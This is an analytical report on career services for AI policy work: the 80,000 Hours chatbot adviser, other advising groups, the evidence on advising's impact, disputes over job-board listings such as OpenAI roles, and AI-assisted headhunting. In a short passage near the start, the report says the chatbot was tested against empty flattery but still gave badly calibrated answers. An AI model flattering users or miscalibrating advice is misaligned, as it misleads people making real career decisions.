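80,000 Hours now offers these people a chatbot. It launched a test version, AdvisorBot, in its user portal in late 2025, where advisees could use it to prepare for calls, explore jobs and get advice. It has since opened the tool to everyone, without an application, as its "AI advisor". In *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026) explain that it runs on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and can search the job board, remember what a user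 has told it and email her about deadlines. If she agrees, her details also go into the database that 80,000 Hours searches on behalf of employers.

The team has tried to stop the chatbot from flattering people. One test checks that it doesn't give empty encouragement to users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch. Addison still admitted seeing badly calibrated answers, and recommended talking over any conclusions with a friend or mentor.

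The chatbot also relies on its model's original training for much of its knowledge of 80,000 Hours' articles, though it is instructed to search when details or recency matter. This risks outdated advice on AI policy, where 80,000 Hours has reversed its position more than once and left the old pages online. The chatbot also can't call a committee's staff director to vouch for someone.

### What the ratings measure

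Users gave the chatbot an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses, almost the same as the 6.03 that advisees gave human advisers in 2024. This doesn't mean the two are equally good. Users see the rating request after the chatbot's fourth message, so the average excludes anyone who quit earlier, and they answer before they have had time to act on the advice. The groups also differ, because 80,000 Hours selects the people who talk to its human advisers.

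A usefulness rating shows whether people felt the conversation was worth having, and a sharp drop would be a good reason to investigate. But it is little evidence of an effect on careers, because an advisee may be grateful for a call that changed nothing, or resent one that rightly steered her away from a job she wanted. The average for human advisers stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 while the number of calls multiplied and advisees were selected more strictly, so it doesn't seem to respond much to changes in the service.

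80,000 Hours also reports that 95 per cent of advisees would recommend advising to a friend and that 76 per cent changed their plans to something with a higher impact. The second figure is more relevant, but it measures changes in plans rather than jobs taken, and the advisees themselves judged which plan was better, probably by standards they had learned from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people answered or when. *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an earlier version of the page, gave the same two percentages when 80,000 Hours claimed to have helped over 5,000 people, so they may come from an old survey.

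### Successif, High Impact Professionals and Probably Good

Successif gives its advisees much of the practical help that 80,000 Hours leaves out. *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* (2025) describes an advising relationship that can last for months, with mock interviews, comments on applications and regular progress checks. Since 2023, Successif has reserved most of its one-to-one sessions for people moving into AI work, a change it announced that year in *Join our AI program*.

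By mid-2025 Successif had held over 400 sessions with more than 200 people, or about two each, which suggests that many people received only brief advising. It doesn't report what share found jobs. Its examples include a school principal who was offered a job as research manager at an AI governance think tank, and another advisee who spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Successif warns that a single job can attract over a thousand applicants, and it advises people not to take yet another course just to avoid rejection.

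High Impact Professionals mainly teaches groups. According to its *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program*, 79 of the 359 people (22 per cent) in the first seven rounds of its free six-week course moved into careers it considers high-impact, including founding charities and starting companies to earn money to give away. People who sign up already want a change, so some of the 79 would have moved without the course.

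High Impact Professionals counted 36 career changes across its programmes in 2024. In a summary on the EA Forum, it reported more than 50 for 2025, when it had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers. It also removed a few earlier cases from its count because the moves had never happened. Few organisations publicly correct their results downwards, and this correction shows that a count made soon after a course can be too high.

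Probably Good, which advises people at any career stage, relaunched its one-to-one service in 2025. It said in *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) that it had since roughly doubled the amount of advising it could offer. When it published an account of its growth, a reader asked how it separates the outcomes it caused from those that would have happened anyway, particularly in a tough job market.

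In these accounts, none of the services says how many of its advisees moved into AI policy. 80,000 Hours comes closest, listing places where former advisees work, including the US government, RAND and Britain's AI Safety Institute, but it gives no numbers and doesn't claim that advising led to those jobs.

### A randomised trial

The closest thing to a fair test comes from a different field. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to work for animals, ran a randomised trial of calls similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. Its paper, *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, reports that 134 people applied for a call of about an hour. The organisation randomly chose 68 to invite and told the rest that it couldn't help. Sixty-two took the call. Six months after applying, both groups were surveyed about their attitudes, their career plans and what they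 had done since.

Animal Advocacy Careers read the results as tentative evidence that the calls helped. But the difference in career plans was not statistically significant, and attitudes barely changed. More people failed to complete the survey in the control group than in the invited group, so the two sets of answers may have come from different kinds of people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids the problem of missing answers. It found the results promising but called the method subjective and the period too short for most people to have carried out a new plan.

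A parallel trial tested a nine-week online course. Each extra call took about two hours of staff time, while each extra student on the course took almost none. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that a call helped each person slightly more but that the course was slightly better value.

The trial was probably too small to be conclusive. If 10 per cent of people change jobs without a call and 20 per cent do with one, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The small organisations would struggle to find that many. In a comment on *Why you should apply for career advising*, Animal Advocacy Careers said it knew of only eight career changes from a year of advising.

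80,000 Hours could easily find 400 people for a randomized trial. It could pick the applicants it is least sure about, offer calls to a random half, and look up everyone's jobs two or three years later. The trial would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, not the strongest ones, and it wouldn't show whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the jobs that advised people took. In its May 2026 advert, 80,000 Hours said a new adviser might design and run analyses of whether advising works.

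## Job boards and the choice of what to list

Anyone can use a job board, including the thousands of people 80,000 Hours turns down for advising each year. On a curated board, staff choose which vacancies to list, so each listing is also a small piece of career advice. The 80,000 Hours board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024. People in effective altruism have argued for years about which jobs belong on it.

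### From vacancy to listing

Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of employers they already follow. They also hear of jobs from experts, colleagues and members of the public, who can send in a link. 80,000 Hours says in the board's FAQ that it lists jobs that might help someone either work on one of the problems it considers most pressing or build the career capital to do so later.

If the reviewer knows the employer and the type of job, checking the details normally takes less than a minute. Unfamiliar employers and doubtful cases take longer, and staff sometimes ask an outside expert. In 2024 staff published about 21 vacancies per working day and rejected others, so they could hardly study each one. Most decisions must depend on what they already think of the employer. A minute is enough to see that a think tank wants a researcher on chip exports, but not to find out whether its director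 lets researchers publish what they find.

80,000 Hours advises users to treat a listing as a good sign but not to read anything into a job's absence from the board. It expects the board to underrepresent new organisations, large employers with too many vacancies to sift, jobs outside the United States and Britain, and fields that its staff know less well. It also has trouble assessing adverts that aren't in English. These gaps matter for AI policy because governments are large employers and most advertise in their own languages, so someone who wants to work on AI in an Italian ministry, for example, will probably have to look elsewhere.

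### Tags and ranking

Each listing has tags that users can filter by, such as the field and the experience required. In a discussion of biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous outbreaks) as a career, the board's manager, Conor Barnes, said that 113 of the 287 biosecurity jobs it posted in 2025 were tagged only for people with at most four years' experience. A job seeker replied that many full-time jobs with a junior tag also accept senior applicants or require a postgraduate degree. The tags show whom employers will consider, but the people they hire may be quite different.

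Users can sort the board in four ways. "New" puts the latest jobs first, and "Closing" goes by deadline. "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked" combine a job's age with a rating from staff, using a formula that 80,000 Hours adapted from the technology news site Hacker News:

score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^p

The exponent p is 1.8 for "Recent Ranked" and 1.1 for "Ranked". A higher exponent makes a job sink faster as it ages, so someone who chooses "Ranked" is relying much more heavily on the opinion of the staff. If staff rate a Senate committee job 9 and a think tank's events job 1, the Senate job has five times the score at the same age. When the events job is five working days old, the Senate job will appear above it if the Senate job is less than about 12 working days old under "Recent Ranked", or less than about 22 under "Ranked".

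In 2025, 80,000 Hours used the order of jobs on its board to help carry out its new strategy. When it announced the strategy that March, it said it planned to draw more attention to high-impact jobs on the board. By the middle of the year, it had added tags to highlight particular jobs and tried sorting by relevance as well as date. Its page of recommended employers used to show the top organisations for each problem, but now focused on those with promising openings for people who want AGI to go well, including some in biosecurity. 80,000 Hours kept posting jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but spent less time looking for them and warned that it might miss less established employers.

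Later in 2025, 80,000 Hours tested other ranking formulas and found that the existing one performed best, though it didn't say by what measure. Clicks would be easiest to count, but a ranking that attracts the most clicks might not lead the most people to jobs they can get.

### Alerts, tracking and other boards

The user portal that contains the 80,000 Hours chatbot also recommends jobs to each user and lets them track their applications. The team put so much effort into the portal in the last quarter of 2025 that the job board missed its target for clicks. If users also record their offers there, 80,000 Hours will see outcomes it now has to ask employers about.

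Users can also build their own tools, because 80,000 Hours offers its listings as a spreadsheet. *80k's job board has an amazing Airtable view* describes a version for software developers, which its creators made in an hour or two. A search of the main board for "engineering" had returned 170 jobs, three-quarters of them unrelated to software.

Probably Good has a board with more than 1,600 jobs and a public spreadsheet that can send alerts through the messaging service Slack. When it announced the spreadsheet, a user described a program he had made for his sister that collects vacancies from Probably Good, 80,000 Hours, LinkedIn, Indeed and other sites. The program removes duplicates, uses a language model to score how well each job suits her, and messages her the best ones. It had sent her about 130 jobs in a few weeks.

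The *Opportunities Board* on effectivealtruism.org lists internships, courses, volunteer work and conferences as well as jobs, and focuses more on effective altruist organisations than the 80,000 Hours board does. Animal Advocacy Careers has a board for jobs in animal welfare. AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, has a page for jobs in that field. The same think tank vacancy can appear on several of these boards, which adds to the risk of double counting.

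Barnes recommends choosing a job board based on one's expectations about AI. He selects jobs on the assumption that AI will transform society in the coming years, and thinks that people with no firm view on the timing will find more variety elsewhere. For someone who has already settled on AI policy, it makes more sense to check several boards, since skimming duplicate listings takes a few minutes and she could otherwise miss a suitable vacancy.

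### Clicks and placements

Use of the 80,000 Hours board has grown much faster than the number of jobs on it. The last column of the table shows clicks per vacancy.

| Year | Vacancies | Clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

80,000 Hours said in its 2025 review that over two years it had more than halved the staff time spent on its job board, while clicks doubled. It credited automation and a better design.

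By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, or one for about every 6,800 clicks and every 39 vacancies. It thinks its records may understate placements by a factor of up to three, because news of them arrives late and many people never report back. Three times as many would be 426 placements, or one for about every 2,300 clicks and every 13 vacancies.

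The two ratios show why traffic is a poor measure of success, but they don't mean that the board works badly. A click takes almost no effort, and one person may open 50 adverts in an evening without applying for any of them. Clicks rose by 23 per cent between 2023 and 2024, which could mean that more people found jobs or that the same number of people faced more competition and looked at more adverts.

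The 142 placements include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. A chart in 80,000 Hours' update for late 2025 has a category for fellowships, scholarships, volunteering and contract work. 80,000 Hours singles out two programmes in this category as especially exciting, the Horizon fellowship and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Someone who finds the Horizon fellowship on the board and spends a year in a Senate office has had a serious start in AI policy, but a few weekends of volunteering that may lead nowhere can also count as one placement.

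80,000 Hours may have undercounted placements because it hasn't heard about some of them. Correcting the count wouldn't show how many of the people it has heard about would have found the same vacancy on the employer's own website.

### The survey of employers

80,000 Hours has also asked employers what they get from the board. In its update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported the results of a survey of 91 organisations:

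- It learned of about 181 new placements that it attributes to the board, or two per organisation.
- Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8 per cent of the top candidates.
- The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024.
- The board sent more low-quality candidates than it had in 2024.

"New" seems to mean new to 80,000 Hours, so some of the 181 people may have started work before 2025. Comparing that figure with the 142 placements in 2024 therefore can't show whether the board is becoming more effective.

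The share of top candidates is the most informative of these results. It means that about two people on an employer's shortlist of ten would have come from the board. Employers can check this against their application forms, which often ask where people heard of a job, and they have less reason than 80,000 Hours to overstate the board's value. However, only half the organisations gave a usable answer, and those that did may keep better records than the rest or may have had more success with the board. The average could also hide big differences between a small charity that depends on the board and a large institute that gets little from it.

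Employers' satisfaction held steady even though the board sent more weak candidates, perhaps because employers care mainly about getting one or two excellent people and can reject the others quickly. Advertising on the board is also free, and people tend to judge a free service kindly. The extra applications still take time for applicants to write and for employers to read.

80,000 Hours gives the 142 and 181 placements as totals for all fields, with no figure for AI policy. Its 2025 review breaks down placements by employer from 2018 to 2024, but an employer's name doesn't show what kind of job someone took. RAND employs specialists in many subjects besides AI, and an AI company hires security engineers as well as policy staff. To count the people the board has helped into AI policy, 80,000 Hours would have to sort its records by job. This shouldn't be difficult, since it already tags vacancies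 by field when it posts them.

### Impact and career capital

Many users have taken the board to be a list of jobs that do a lot of good. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that it also included jobs that 80,000 Hours valued mainly for the skills and contacts they offered, and that users couldn't tell which were which. In an informal Twitter poll, 55 per cent of the 140 voters said they hadn't known this and that it was important, though the voters weren't a representative sample of the board's users.

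The critic had in mind, for example, an experienced programmer who already has plenty of career capital and now wants to do good with it. He might leave a good employer for one on the board without knowing that 80,000 Hours saw the new job as training. In a worse case, 80,000 Hours might have listed the job in the hope that someone would improve a harmful organisation from the inside. The employer's advert wouldn't mention that, so he would help the organisation with its existing plans.

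Niel Bowerman, who then ran the board, replied that it wasn't feasible to say how much each job was listed for its impact and how much for career capital. A colleague said that almost every job offers some of both, and that the highest-impact jobs are also excellent for building a career. Some commenters thought that anyone who couldn't judge a job for themselves was unlikely to do much good in it. Others answered that a person can be a very good programmer or accountant without being a good judge of employers. One pointed out that whoever adds a job to the board must have a reason for listing it, and could write that reason down.

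That last argument is persuasive, because a rough label would have helped the programmer even if an exact score was impossible. 80,000 Hours eventually added one, tagging some jobs "Career development" and letting users filter by the tag. In September 2023 the critic said the complaint was mostly resolved.

In August 2026 the critic reopened the issue, writing that the board was misleading again because the explanation of these jobs was hidden in a small menu. Barnes disagreed, saying that every such job has the tag, that the explanation is in a menu people often use, and that learning about policy at a think tank can be a good career move.

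The *Opportunities Board* labels its listings with "routes to impact", which include direct impact and skill-building. It gave both labels to a job managing web products at 80,000 Hours. This supports the point that most jobs offer some of each, but the labels don't help anyone choose if nearly every job gets both.

### Jobs at OpenAI and other AI companies

The argument about AI companies has been more heated, because some critics believe the jobs themselves do harm. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticized 80,000 Hours for hand-picking jobs at companies trying to build AGI. Some of the jobs didn't focus on safety at all, and looked more like lobbying or engineering support. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours replied that working at such a company could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a job outside safety. It took down one advert, for a prompt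 engineer and librarian, because the role no longer met the board's standard.

That July, Raemon (2024) went further in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asking for all of OpenAI's vacancies to be removed. Raemon, who writes on the EA Forum under that name, argued that OpenAI had broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of AI systems more capable than people. It had provided far less and then disbanded the team. It had also used agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, which made it hard for outsiders to learn what the company was like. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but only if they had unusual judgement and a plan for keeping their own views under pressure, qualities that a public job board can't select for.

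Barnes answered that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that the board recommends particular jobs and doesn't endorse employers. He had limited OpenAI's listings to information security and work directly on safety after news stories about the company the month before. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if the models don't leak. Read strictly, the limit on listings excluded most of OpenAI's policy jobs. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours had advised readers to prefer a policy job at a leading AI company to a similar one in Washington.

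Raemon replied that a company can call almost anything safety work. He guessed there was a 60 per cent chance that a job OpenAI had advertised for a researcher in "Alignment Science" was mainly about making AI more capable. He asked what evidence would persuade Barnes to stop listing such jobs. Barnes said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals moved away from safety. He acknowledged that he was assuming the company's descriptions of its teams weren't straightforward lies.

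Outsiders can check whether a team meets this test, but the test is slow. Someone who joined at the start of the year would have spent that year on the wrong work before the team failed the test. The test also suits researchers better than security engineers, who mostly can't publish their work, or policy staff, whose main work may be private meetings with officials.

A commenter called Elizabeth asked what listing OpenAI's safety jobs on the 80,000 Hours board achieved, apart from the value of the jobs themselves. She argued that because OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, someone who learned of the jobs only from the board probably knew too little about the field to do them well. The listing was more likely to affect someone who already knew about the company and was hesitating, by making the job look approved. Her argument applies to placements generally. A board adds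 most when it shows people a vacancy they wouldn't have found, such as a first policy job at a new institute, and least when the employer is famous.

Another commenter objected that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better if people who cared about safety took them. Raemon thought that such people had achieved little at OpenAI, and that the company was good at moving capable staff into harmful work. He expected an extra recruit from effective altruism to do slightly more harm than good, though the effect would be close to zero because someone else could do the job.

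Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, accepted that 80,000 Hours had explained its policy but thought that casual readers would still see a listing as approval of the employer. He suggested two lists, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to support and a longer one for any job that might do good. He said he would think better of the existing design if a survey found that fewer than one in ten users read a listing as an endorsement. Habryka, also a commenter, liked the idea of separate sections but wanted 80,000 Hours to be much blunter about individual employers. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings. In his suggested text for OpenAI, he likened a job there to joining a tobacco company to make its products less harmful.

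80,000 Hours kept the listings and strengthened its warnings. Over the following month, it changed "recommend" to "post" in its note about OpenAI jobs and mentioned concerns about how the company treated its staff. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it replaced a link to "considerations" about working there with one to "concerns about doing harm". Raemon called this an improvement. Another critic wrote that the board was still advertising 33 jobs at Anthropic.

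The new wording is more honest, but it doesn't answer Elizabeth's objection. A reader may reasonably assume that a careers charity would list a job with such a warning only if the job was very good.

### What the board lists now

Barnes has since described the rules for AI companies more fully in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, a page of his EA Forum posts. He says the board doesn't post jobs developing AI capabilities at the leading companies. It also won't post a job he thinks is harmful on balance, even if a well-meaning person might do less harm in it than someone else, or a job that a person would have to do badly to do good. He might list a job in which the average recruit would do harm but a user of the board would do good, though he couldn't immediately think of an example.

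These rules won't reassure critics who think nobody can make very advanced AI safe. One told Barnes that, if they are right, all safety work at the companies only gives the public a false sense of security. Barnes's policy assumes that this view is wrong and that his staff can tell safety work from capabilities work by reading an advert and the team's publications.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*. Barnes, who made the decision, wrote that AI had advanced faster that year than he expected and that experienced people would achieve far more by working on risks from AI. The board still lists jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism, and research on humanity's long-term strategy.

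The board also still lists entry-level and junior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and Barnes planned to widen the criteria for them slightly. He hopes people who take these jobs will learn skills they can later use in AI work. He acknowledged that the employers see the jobs differently, and promised to make the reasoning clearer on the board. A malaria charity, for example, presumably wants a junior analyst who will keep working on malaria. The analyst may want that too, and might be surprised to learn that 80,000 Hours had recommended the job as preparation for another field.

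Barnes considered the objection that some people are better suited to other causes. He replied that every field needs operations, strategy and communications staff, so fit usually depends on the type of job rather than the cause. That is true of an accountant, but less true of an epidemiologist or a lawyer who has spent fifteen years on climate treaties. Some of their skills may transfer to AI policy, but they would give up much of their specialist knowledge and many of their contacts.

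He also reported that 88 per cent of users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, while 8 per cent had clicked only or mostly on other jobs. This suggests few current users will miss the jobs he removed. The figures are weaker evidence of what people wanted in the first place, because the board had been giving AI jobs more prominence throughout that period, and some people looking for other work may have stopped visiting.

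80,000 Hours now links more prominently to the *Opportunities Board*, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. It has also worked with them so that employers it used to support can still advertise. Barnes wrote that he could be wrong about the priority of AI, and that reasonable people might think the other jobs are just as valuable.

After reading news about Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, Barnes removed its listings from the board without telling users. An employer can therefore be missing because 80,000 Hours decided not to list it, although the board's advice is not to infer anything from its absence.

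## Headhunting for AI policy employers

Many of the people best qualified for senior policy posts already have good jobs and aren't looking for another, so employers have to seek them out rather than rely on job boards. 80,000 Hours has helped employers do this since 2018, with a long pause, and has sometimes called the service "sourcing". In August 2026 it had more requests for searches than it could handle.

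### From brief to hire

Suppose a Washington think tank wants a senior researcher on export controls for AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advert from August 2026, a headhunter would first talk to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes about the kind of person he wants. If he has already received a first list of candidates, the headhunter may work from his comments on it instead.

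She then uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft and adjust a rubric for scoring candidates. For this job, the rubric might give most weight to experience at the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and less to academic publications. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people and produces a first list. The headhunter looks at the top 100 to 300 names, removes those who don't fit, and adds anyone else she thinks suitable. She sends the final names, called leads, to the hiring manager.

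He decides which leads to contact, and may ask them to apply or to suggest someone else. Anyone who applies then goes through the think tank's own hiring process. Each search takes the headhunter two to five hours, and she usually works on five or more a week.

She reads 100 to 300 names, less than 2 per cent of the database, so she can catch a poor suggestion but won't notice a good candidate whom the software has ranked 2,000th. 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist*, an advert for someone to improve the system, describes testing new rubrics on old searches for which hiring managers gave feedback, and comparing language models on the same search. If the feedback covers only people who made it onto a list, these tests will be better at reducing bad suggestions than at finding people the system overlooked.

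80,000 Hours handles only this first stage of hiring. In its 2025 review, it said that, unlike traditional headhunters, it didn't pitch jobs to candidates or help assess them. If the best lead is a Commerce Department official with a secure job, the think tank has to persuade her to leave, interview her, test her work and agree on a salary. A large institute has staff for this, but a policy group with six employees might take months to use even an excellent list.

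### The first service, the pause and the restart

80,000 Hours began headhunting as an experiment. It reported in its 2018 review that one employee, Peter McIntyre, spent most of his time on it, which was enough to serve a couple of organisations thoroughly. It expected headhunting to be at least as effective as ordinary advising, though it had only preliminary data. It hoped its headhunters would eventually become a major source of candidates for the safety and policy teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. It also hoped they could help fill senior posts, because its other services appealed most to people under 30.

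By April 2020, 80,000 Hours had two people working on headhunting. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, Todd (2020) wrote that this wasn't enough to cover the most promising jobs in the organisation's main fields, and that he hoped to add a third headhunter within about a year. Instead, 80,000 Hours (2020) merged headhunting with advising because the two had started to overlap, and it paused headhunting in January 2021. It later explained that early data had suggested headhunting was less cost-effective than advising, and that it had too many programmes for the size of its team.

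The comparison with advising can't have been precise. Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, said in a discussion of a later 80,000 Hours review that results from its main measure of career changes arrived years late and depended on judgements about which raters often disagreed. By that measure, according to a comment under *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, advising achieved 10.5 units per staff member in 2017 and 3.6 in 2018. A headhunting service less than three years old would have been hard to compare with a benchmark that changed so much.

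*Gaps and opportunities in the EA talent and recruiting* (2022), co-written by Open Philanthropy's recruiting manager, adds another reason: established professionals who don't know effective altruism have plenty of other options and may not want to change careers. 80,000 Hours said it had backed away from this type of work partly because such people are hard to recruit.

During the pause, the advising team still provided shortlists for a few especially exciting jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest*, a notice seeking someone to lead headhunting. The notice also proposed making more use of what the advisers knew about the people they had met. By then the team was speaking to well over a thousand people a year, so it had far more candidates to suggest than McIntyre had in 2018.

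80,000 Hours restarted the full service in 2023 because its network had grown, there were more suitable jobs in AI safety, policy and security, and it now thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon. Shorter timelines favour headhunting over career guides because an experienced hire can be useful within months. However, none of these reasons is a new measurement of what a search achieves. With the restart, 80,000 Hours reported that its advising team gave more attention to headhunting in 2023 and relatively less to increasing the number of calls.

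### Automation and the return to longer searches

80,000 Hours ran 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024. It sent 1,416 leads in the first year and 3,960 in the second, so the average list grew from 14 names to 31. Each search still took a headhunter two to five hours.

In late April 2025, 80,000 Hours launched an automated version. The hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list, and a member of staff checked it and sent it within one or two working days. A search could take as little as five minutes of human work. 80,000 Hours delivered 100 searches that quarter, when it had never delivered more than 47 in a quarter before. It said it could now comfortably produce 10 to 20 lists a week, and that the main limit had become the number of worthwhile jobs to search for.

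80,000 Hours was very unsure whether the automated lists were as good as the old ones, and staff still sifted candidates by hand for some searches. In its update for late 2025, it announced that it would shift its development effort from fully automated searches to searches led by people with help from AI. It thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and that doing them would also teach it how to improve the automated tool.

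A list of 31 candidates can take five minutes to make, but a hiring manager who spends five minutes on each name needs more than two and a half hours to review it. A headhunter who spends that long removing unsuitable people can save him most of the work, and she knows from talking to him what he meant by "policy experience", which a form may not capture. Automation was most useful while staff time limited the number of searches. Once the number of important jobs became the limit, it made sense to spend more time on each.

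The two to five hours per search in the 2026 advert match the figure from before automation, but the headhunter now spends them differently. The model goes through the whole database, and she concentrates on the brief and the few hundred people who score best. 80,000 Hours completed 187 searches in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the quarter when it introduced the automated version. At two to five hours each, those searches would take about 370 to 940 hours, or roughly what one or two people can work in three months.

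### What the searches have produced

80,000 Hours has published several counts of its results, with different periods and definitions.

| Period | Count | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to the 2025 review | 491 searches, 24 placements | Placements on which the search had some counterfactual effect |
| 2025, up to the review | 15 placements | The employer wasn't otherwise considering the person, who hadn't applied by another route |
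| Late 2025 | 647 "strong new leads" | People a hiring manager hadn't known about and then contacted |
| April to June 2026 | 187 searches for 79 organisations, over 2,000 contacts | Times a hiring manager contacted a suggested candidate |
| 2025 to August 2026 | More than 40 people placed | People the service "helped place" in an opportunity |

These counts overlap, so adding them would count some people two or three times. The 15 placements from 2025, for example, are presumably included in both the 24 and the 40. Lucia De Santis, who coordinated the organisation's hiring announcement in August 2026, gives the same figures for people placed and for searches in the latest quarter. She also works at 80,000 Hours, so this isn't an independent check.

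The 24 known placements came from 491 searches, a rate of about 5 per cent. That rate was bound to rise, because hiring takes months and many of the searches were recent. If the 24 include the 15 placements in 2025, the other nine came from 2023 and 2024, when 80,000 Hours ran 227 searches. The rate would then be 4 per cent for those two years and nearly 6 per cent for the 264 searches in 2025. The numbers are small, and some people hired in 2025 may have come from earlier searches, but there is no sign that automation made searches much less successful.

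Since January 2025, 80,000 Hours has run about 575 searches, not counting the last months of 2025. The review covers 264 of these, and the rest took place in 2026, about 124 in the first quarter and 187 in the second. Over the whole period, 80,000 Hours knows of 40 placements for which it claims some credit. That is about 7 per cent of the searches counted, and including the missing months would lower the figure.

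80,000 Hours described the 15 cases as people taking jobs that otherwise probably wouldn't have been filled. But its definition establishes only that the employer probably wouldn't have found that particular person, and somebody else might have filled the job.

Contacts are a stricter measure than leads sent, because the hiring manager has to think a person is worth emailing. Searches averaged about 11 contacts in the second quarter of 2026, up from about six in the first. The lists may have improved, or employers may have decided to approach more people for each job. The 2,000 contacts aren't comparable with the 647 strong new leads, because one person may account for several contacts and some contacts may be with people the hiring manager already knew.

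80,000 Hours doesn't say what share of its searches are for policy jobs. In 2025 it described its clients as hiring managers in AI safety and governance, including some filling jobs in biosecurity or field-building that support this work. Bowerman wrote that year that headhunting had always focused on AI because the team was too small to cover more. Nearly all searches therefore have some connection to AI.

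Headhunting probably suits policy employers with more freedom in hiring. Think tanks, advocacy groups and companies can approach anyone they like, and congressional offices also have a lot of freedom. A civil service department usually has to advertise the job and assess every applicant under the same rules. A headhunter can still tell a good candidate about the vacancy, but the hiring manager may then have to treat her like any other applicant.

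### Who is missing from the database

80,000 Hours has compared the lists of leads it sent to employers with the people they eventually hired. *Talent Database Lead*, its advert for someone to expand and improve the database, estimates a one in six chance that the person hired was on the list. About half of those hired weren't in the database, and about a third were in it but weren't on the list.

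80,000 Hours concludes that it is often one of an employer's best sources of candidates, but that it also misses many of the strongest people. Both conclusions seem right. But some people on the list may have applied already, so those who were hired weren't necessarily hired because of the list. This is probably one reason the one-in-six figure is so much higher than the number of placements per search. Another is that some searches end without a hire.

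The four people who were in the database but not on the list may be easier to include in future lists than the six who weren't in the database. 80,000 Hours says it sometimes overlooks suitable people because it knows too little about their experience, strengths or interests. A rubric can score only what is in a candidate's record, so someone who has had a long call with an adviser may rank above a better candidate whose record is just an old CV. The team hopes to collect more information on the quality of people's work and the jobs they would consider, partly from programme staff who know them.

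For the highest-priority searches, nearly two-thirds of the people hired were not in the database. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the difference, but these searches may often be for senior or specialised jobs, and its other services have mainly attracted younger people. According to its *Recruiting terms & privacy policy*, 80,000 Hours can get information about candidates from applications to attend Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series, and from what people tell its staff. An official who has spent ten years on export controls may never have had a reason to apply or to talk to the staff. She could be the best candidate for the think tank's job, but if she isn't in the database, changing the rubric won't help to find her.

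Headhunting may also share the bias towards familiar employers that *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* criticises in 80,000 Hours' articles, job board and advice. According to the advert for headhunters, staff should already understand some of the organisations the service works for, and existing networks in AI safety or governance are an advantage. Such staff can quickly judge whether someone would suit an institute they know, but they may find it harder to assess a candidate who has spent their career in a trade ministry.

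Some employers may want candidates from inside the network. *Gaps and opportunities in the EA talent and recruiting* accepts that effective altruist organisations have reason to be wary of people who don't share their aims, but suggests that they had become too cautious. Some outsiders have incompatible values, while others interview badly only because they don't know the movement's habits. Rejecting the second group is a serious mistake in policy hiring, because they may know how a rule gets through an agency when insiders don't.

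80,000 Hours treats the database as its biggest constraint. It offers the database's manager £112,000 to £130,000 in London, compared with £84,000 to £109,000 for a headhunter. The new manager might run campaigns aimed at particular groups or agree to share data with fellowships and training programmes. Sharing data would add good candidates quickly, but many of those programmes recruit from the same circles as 80,000 Hours. Campaigns aimed at trade lawyers or congressional staff would do more to reduce the bias, though it would take longer to find out whether they worked.

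### Consent and personal data

80,000 Hours' recruiting terms allow it to assess people for jobs using their answers on conference applications, which applicants may not expect. The terms also cover applications for jobs elsewhere that a candidate has agreed to share. 80,000 Hours may use the information to judge whether a candidate suits a client's job, contact her about it and tell the client about her.

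80,000 Hours' *Website Privacy Notice* (2025) names both the company and the charity as "controllers" under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, meaning they are responsible for how they use people's data. The notice lists headhunting as one purpose for which they may use it. The law requires a lawful basis for each use, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights don't outweigh. According to its *Privacy Policy* for job applicants, the environmental law charity ClientEarth relies on legitimate interests to run its recruitment, but asks for consent to keep people in a talent pool for later jobs.

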